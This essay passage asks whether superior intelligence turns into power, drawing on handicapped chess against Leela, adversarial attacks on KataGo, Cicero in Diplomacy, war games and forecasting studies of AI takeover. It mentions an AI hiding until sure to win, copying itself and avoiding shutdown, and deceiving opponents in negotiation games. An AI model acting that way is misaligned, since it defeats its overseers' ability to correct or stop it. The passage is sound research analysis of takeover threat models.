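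The contrast suggests that intelligence produces results very quickly when an actor can try again with little loss, check the result and act without other people's consent. War and government usually lack at least one of these conditions. Some parts of them meet all three, including code-breaking, weapon design and some hacking, so proponents have good reason to expect rapid gains there.

But the comparison does not measure how much effect friction has. The developers used public tools, some of them several years old, while many of the mathematical results came from the newest unreleased models. Mathematicians and developers also count success at different points. A proof completes a mathematician's work, but anyone who wants to change the world still has to put it to use, much as a developer still has to release committed code. In October Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any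 of the 372 results, although he expected some of the ideas to prove useful once people understood them. One result was a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which phones and scanners do constantly, but the improvement is so slight that he does not expect anyone to use it soon.

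## Tests that could separate the two views

Nobody has yet held a capability lead large enough to show whether it would overcome these obstacles. Letting an AI try to seize a country would test this directly, and success would be strong evidence for proponents, but the test would be reckless because it could overthrow a government.

Either side could explain away most smaller results. If a state with a superb AI adviser lost a war, proponents could say the next model would have won it. If the state won, skeptics could say the enemy was weak or cared little about the outcome. Baldwin criticized analysts who blamed every defeat on unskilled leaders for the same reason.

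### Calvinball and the opposite mistake

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon illustrates "AGI Calvinball" with a series of hypothetical AI capabilities and countermeasures. An AI might break into a country's nuclear command system, so the country disconnects the system from outside networks. The AI might then build a perfect missile shield, so the country smuggles small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon responds "That would really be something" to the possibility that the AI could detect every smuggler, but offers no further countermeasure.

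He adds that under such assumptions, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build the AI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own leaders with it. Proponents who want their own country to win the race must therefore assume some limits too.

Skeptics make the opposite mistake when they assume AI will never be able to do what it cannot do now. AI's rapid gains in persuasion show how risky that assumption is.

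*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests a way to keep proponents from giving the AI new powers as they argue. It examines one route to domination at a time, such as drone swarms or cyberweapons, and applies the same questions to each, including how mature the technology is, what materials it needs, how long someone would have to control the AI, and what could counter it. The paper predicts that the first dangerous technologies will be ones people already foresee, as H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Skeptics could similarly commit in advance to what result would convince them that an obstacle had been overcome.

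### Chess with missing pieces

Handicap games measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In chess, the stronger player gives "odds" by starting without some pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes a 2023 test against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master and 2850 for the best human. Based on these ratings, titotal's chance of beating Stockfish with equal pieces was about one in 1.3 million.

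When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half. Without a rook, it lost only once in about 50 games. titotal concluded that no intelligence can overcome a large enough shortage of resources.

But Stockfish was a poor choice for the test. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so it is unlikely to set traps that only a weaker player would fall into. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against people who make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that when Leela starts without a queen, a human now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in fast games.

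The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong succeeded. In the table, bullet games give each player about a minute, blitz games a few minutes and classical games more than an hour:

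| Leela's handicap | Speed | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| A rook | Classical | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | Xiong | Xiong won 20–14 |
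| A queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drawn match |

A queen is therefore worth much less against a machine than titotal's games suggested, and skeptics should be wary of calling any particular handicap decisive. But titotal's broader conclusion holds, because a strong enough human can still beat Leela with enough extra material.

Time matters almost as much as material. Leela Chess Zero estimates that when Leela lacks a rook, strong humans play about 600 rating points better in classical games than in blitz. The standard formula for the score that a player can expect against someone rated *d* points lower is

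1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 97 percent when the rating difference *d* is 600. Leela's developers think that at classical speed, an international master rated about 2400 would break even against Leela if it started without a rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even if it started without a knight.

In the classical games, Leela usually won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent made a mistake. The five human wins came from trading pieces and reaching simpler endings, and every winner scored at least 97 percent for move accuracy. If conflict is similar, the side with more resources should slow and simplify it, while a cleverer but weaker AI should hurry. The AI would then do better in a crisis where leaders have half an hour to decide than in a long occupation.

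Extra pieces also help good players more than bad ones. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, valued a knight at about 1,000 rating points for a player near international master level but only about 50 for an average eight-year-old. In chess, poor play often explains failures of power because everyone is playing the same game, although Baldwin rejected it as the usual explanation for such failures.

### Odd strategies against superhuman Go programs

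In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games without playing Go well. Their best-known trick makes KataGo overlook the danger to a ring-shaped group of its own stones. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

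Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training. A new attacker, trained with 6 percent as much computing power as KataGo, won 91 percent of games by getting it to give away two stones at a crucial moment.
- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. Another new attacker then won 81 percent of games with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power.
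- They built a program around a different type of neural network, but the ring trick beat it too.

The attackers did worse when the defenders had more time to search for moves, though some still won about half their games.

A program can therefore be far better than any human on average and still have weaknesses that a much weaker opponent can exploit. But the attackers found these weaknesses by playing a huge number of games against the program itself. A threatened state would need a copy of the leader's AI, or something very similar, to do the same. It would also have to keep its discovery secret until it mattered, because the leader could respond by changing models.

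Board games leave out much of what the paradox is about. titotal acknowledges that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favor the more intelligent side. But an AI's shortage of resources could be far worse than a missing queen. An AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity. A reader replied that a superintelligence would stay hidden until it was sure to win.

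Chess pieces also never refuse an order, and the winner does not have to govern the losing side. Handicap games are good evidence about misjudgment, weaker evidence about disarming a rival, and almost none about legitimacy.

### Games with alliances

*Diplomacy* includes two of the missing elements, persuasion and opposing coalitions. Seven players represent European powers before the First World War and try to capture most of the 34 "supply centers" on the map. They negotiate in private, with no binding promises, then reveal their moves at the same time.

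Meta's program Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league in 2022. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes about two dozen later games between Cicero and humans. Cicero won nearly all of them, even though its opponents could reliably tell that it was a machine and so could have combined against it. It was less persuasive than the humans and deceived them less, so its success came mainly from better moves.

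The researchers also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. The most useful kind of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centers, which may have been chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Between equally skilled players, a better starting position was worth far more than the ability to talk. Cicero's wins against humans support the proponents on tactics, but they don't show that a machine can break up a coalition by persuasion.

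Communication may matter more among humans. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that players who discussed specific moves tended to gain more supply centers. The correlation was only 0.24, and it may be partly because players in strong positions have more moves to discuss.

Experts have also learned from Meta's program Diplodocus, which plays a version of the game without messages. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it did very well with strategies that experienced players usually avoid. One expert thought copying such a strategy could improve his average result, but hated the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. That reluctance lowers a player's score over a season, but it might be wise in a war a country can fight only once.

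The newest experiment with human players uses a simpler game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four players a map of 12 territories and secretly told each which two regions to conquer. Players could make private deals and break them. Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and won 41.5 percent. A mixture of language models playing from the same positions won 22 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent, which was not significantly different from the human rate, though it played against other AIs instead of people.

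The humans bargained harder, promising to send an opponent troops in about one of every 16 deals, while the average AI did so in more than one of every three. Barring an AI from negotiation cut its win rate from 22.2 to 12.3 percent. Instructing the AI to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7 percent. Some of the models' weakness may therefore come from training them to be helpful, and a developer could change that training.

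In two-party talks, AI already haggles over a price at least as well as trained people. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 bargained with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. It got 60.3 percent of the available gain when haggling over the price of a property. When negotiating a job offer with several terms, it got 46.2 percent, which is not clearly different from half. Unlike a country facing an ultimatum, both sides could walk away from these talks without much loss.

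None of these experiments directly tests whether others will balance against a known leader. Researchers could test this by giving one player a much stronger model than the rest and telling everyone which player has it. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, provides software that lets any language model play the full game without special training, so the test would be easy to repeat. In a seven-player game, a leader with no advantage would win about one game in seven. If the leader won half its games even after the others had been warned, proponents would have good evidence that skill can defeat balancing. If the others held it to one in seven, the result would favor skeptics.

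### War games with assumed advantages

A war game can include what board games leave out, such as supply problems, frightened civilians and generals who disobey. The organizers can also give one side an AI that nobody has built, but they then have to decide what the AI achieves. If an umpire rules that it finds 99 percent of the enemy's missiles, the players learn how people might react to such an AI, but not whether one could exist.

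The American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 shows how much a war game's result can depend on its organizers. They gave the American side sensors and networks that the military expected to have several years later. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sent orders by motorcycle and sank 16 simulated American ships with missiles and small boats. The organizers put the ships back and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. They said they needed to continue because the exercise had other things to test, but Van Riper complained that they had guaranteed the result.

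Newer games concern AI itself. In *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and companies competing to develop advanced AI. In 2024 its designers described lessons from 43 games, including how easily a race becomes unstable and how much depends on cooperation. These lessons are useful to governments, but they come from players' reactions to imagined technologies, and the game's rules and facilitators determine what those technologies do. The nuclear crisis games that Payne describes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gave neither side a lead.

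A better design would give one side real advantages. Its players could read some of the enemy's messages, take ten times as long over each decision, or replay a failed move. The organizers could increase these advantages until that side usually won, and repeat the exercise with aims from different steps of the ladder. Other people could play the occupied population and earn money for getting the occupier to leave. If the occupier needed only slightly greater advantages to govern than to disarm its enemy, the result would support the proponents' view. But nobody would be risking their life, so the game would probably understate resolve.

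### Wars that have already happened

Historical conflicts involve real deaths and real resolve, but each existing dataset covers only part of the evidence needed to test the two views. Arreguín-Toft's relates the outcome to the gap in strength, and Sullivan's relates it to the aim. A better dataset would record the strength gap, the aim and the outcome of each conflict, and would separate a lead in skill or technology from one in population or wealth.

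Both sides would expect a larger lead to make it easier to drive out an army. Proponents would also expect it to make governing much easier, while skeptics would expect it to help little. Researchers would need about 93 conflicts with a small lead and 93 with a large one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 70 percent. Arreguín-Toft counted only 43 asymmetric wars in each half of the twentieth century, and only some of those were attempts to govern.

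The researchers would also have to include disputes in which the weaker side gave in without fighting. The people recording each actor's aims should not know how the conflict ended. Someone who knows that the United States lost in Vietnam may describe its aims there as more ambitious than its aims in a war it won.

Even a perfect dataset would cover only humans' advantages over other humans. If success at governing rose steadily with the size of the advantage, proponents could reasonably expect the rise to continue. If it did not rise, they could still argue that a superintelligence would be different in kind, but they could no longer cite history as support.

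### Two camps look for a question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 participants who were worried about AI were all experts in the field, while the 11 skeptics were mostly superforecasters. The median worried participant gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12 percent. These forecasts don't directly measure disagreement over the paradox, since someone could think that AI would be able to take over but would not want to. Still, an AI acting for itself could hardly cause such a catastrophe without turning superior intelligence into power.

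The participants debated for weeks, but neither group moved much toward the other. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point on average, weighting a yes and a no by their probabilities.

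One observation does little to settle the disagreement, even if both groups interpret it the same way. Suppose they agree that some event is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If the event happens, each group should multiply its odds of a catastrophe by ten. The skeptics would go from 0.12 percent to about 1.2 percent, and the worried group from 20 percent to about 71 percent, so the gap between them would grow in percentage points. To bring the skeptics to 50 percent, the event would have to be more than 800 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming.

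The Institute found that the groups mostly agreed about the next few years but disagreed about what would happen later and how quickly the world tends to change. Their forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the worried group gave 40 percent.

In 2025 the Institute checked the short-term forecasts from a larger tournament it had held in 2022. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the most accurate short-term forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about the long term, so the results did not show whether to trust the more worried forecasters or the less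 worried ones. Progress in mathematics is also evidence about how large a capability lead could become, but not about what its holder could do with it.

### Observations to look for

A test of one cause of failure at a time could be more informative, because the two sides make different predictions about each. Researchers and governments could look for the following:

| Cause of failure | Would favor proponents | Would favor skeptics | Safe to obtain in advance? |
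|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgment | AI clearly beats top forecasters at predicting how opponents will respond to threats | Its lead disappears when opponents try to surprise it | Yes for trade disputes and games; no for nuclear war |
| Lack of local knowledge | AI finds volunteers hiding in a city who know how it searches | It finds only those who make mistakes or whom someone betrays | Yes, but without the fear of reprisals |
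| Weak persuasion | Committed opponents make real sacrifices after talking with AI, and still agree with it a year later | AI moves only the undecided, or only toward cheap actions | Partly, since researchers cannot ethically ask for large sacrifices |
| Limited manpower | Robots search houses and patrol streets with one support worker for every ten people they replace | They need almost as many people as they replace | Yes, from armies and police forces that already use robots |
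| Resolve and lack of legitimacy | A hostile population starts volunteering information and doing careful work for a ruler who relies on AI | It obeys only where the ruler can check | No; paid games and past occupations are weak substitutes |
| Opposing coalitions | A player whom everyone knows to be the strongest keeps winning alliance games | The others unite and hold it to an equal share | Yes in games; among states, only as a lead grows |
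| Nuclear retaliation | In exercises, AI finds all of its own country's hidden submarines and missile trucks at once, even after crews change their methods | It keeps missing a few | Partly; a rival's forces may behave differently, and the results would be secret |
| Friction | AI completes large projects, such as new factories, several times faster on the first attempt | Designs arrive faster, but the finished projects do not | Yes for civilian projects; no for a surprise attack |
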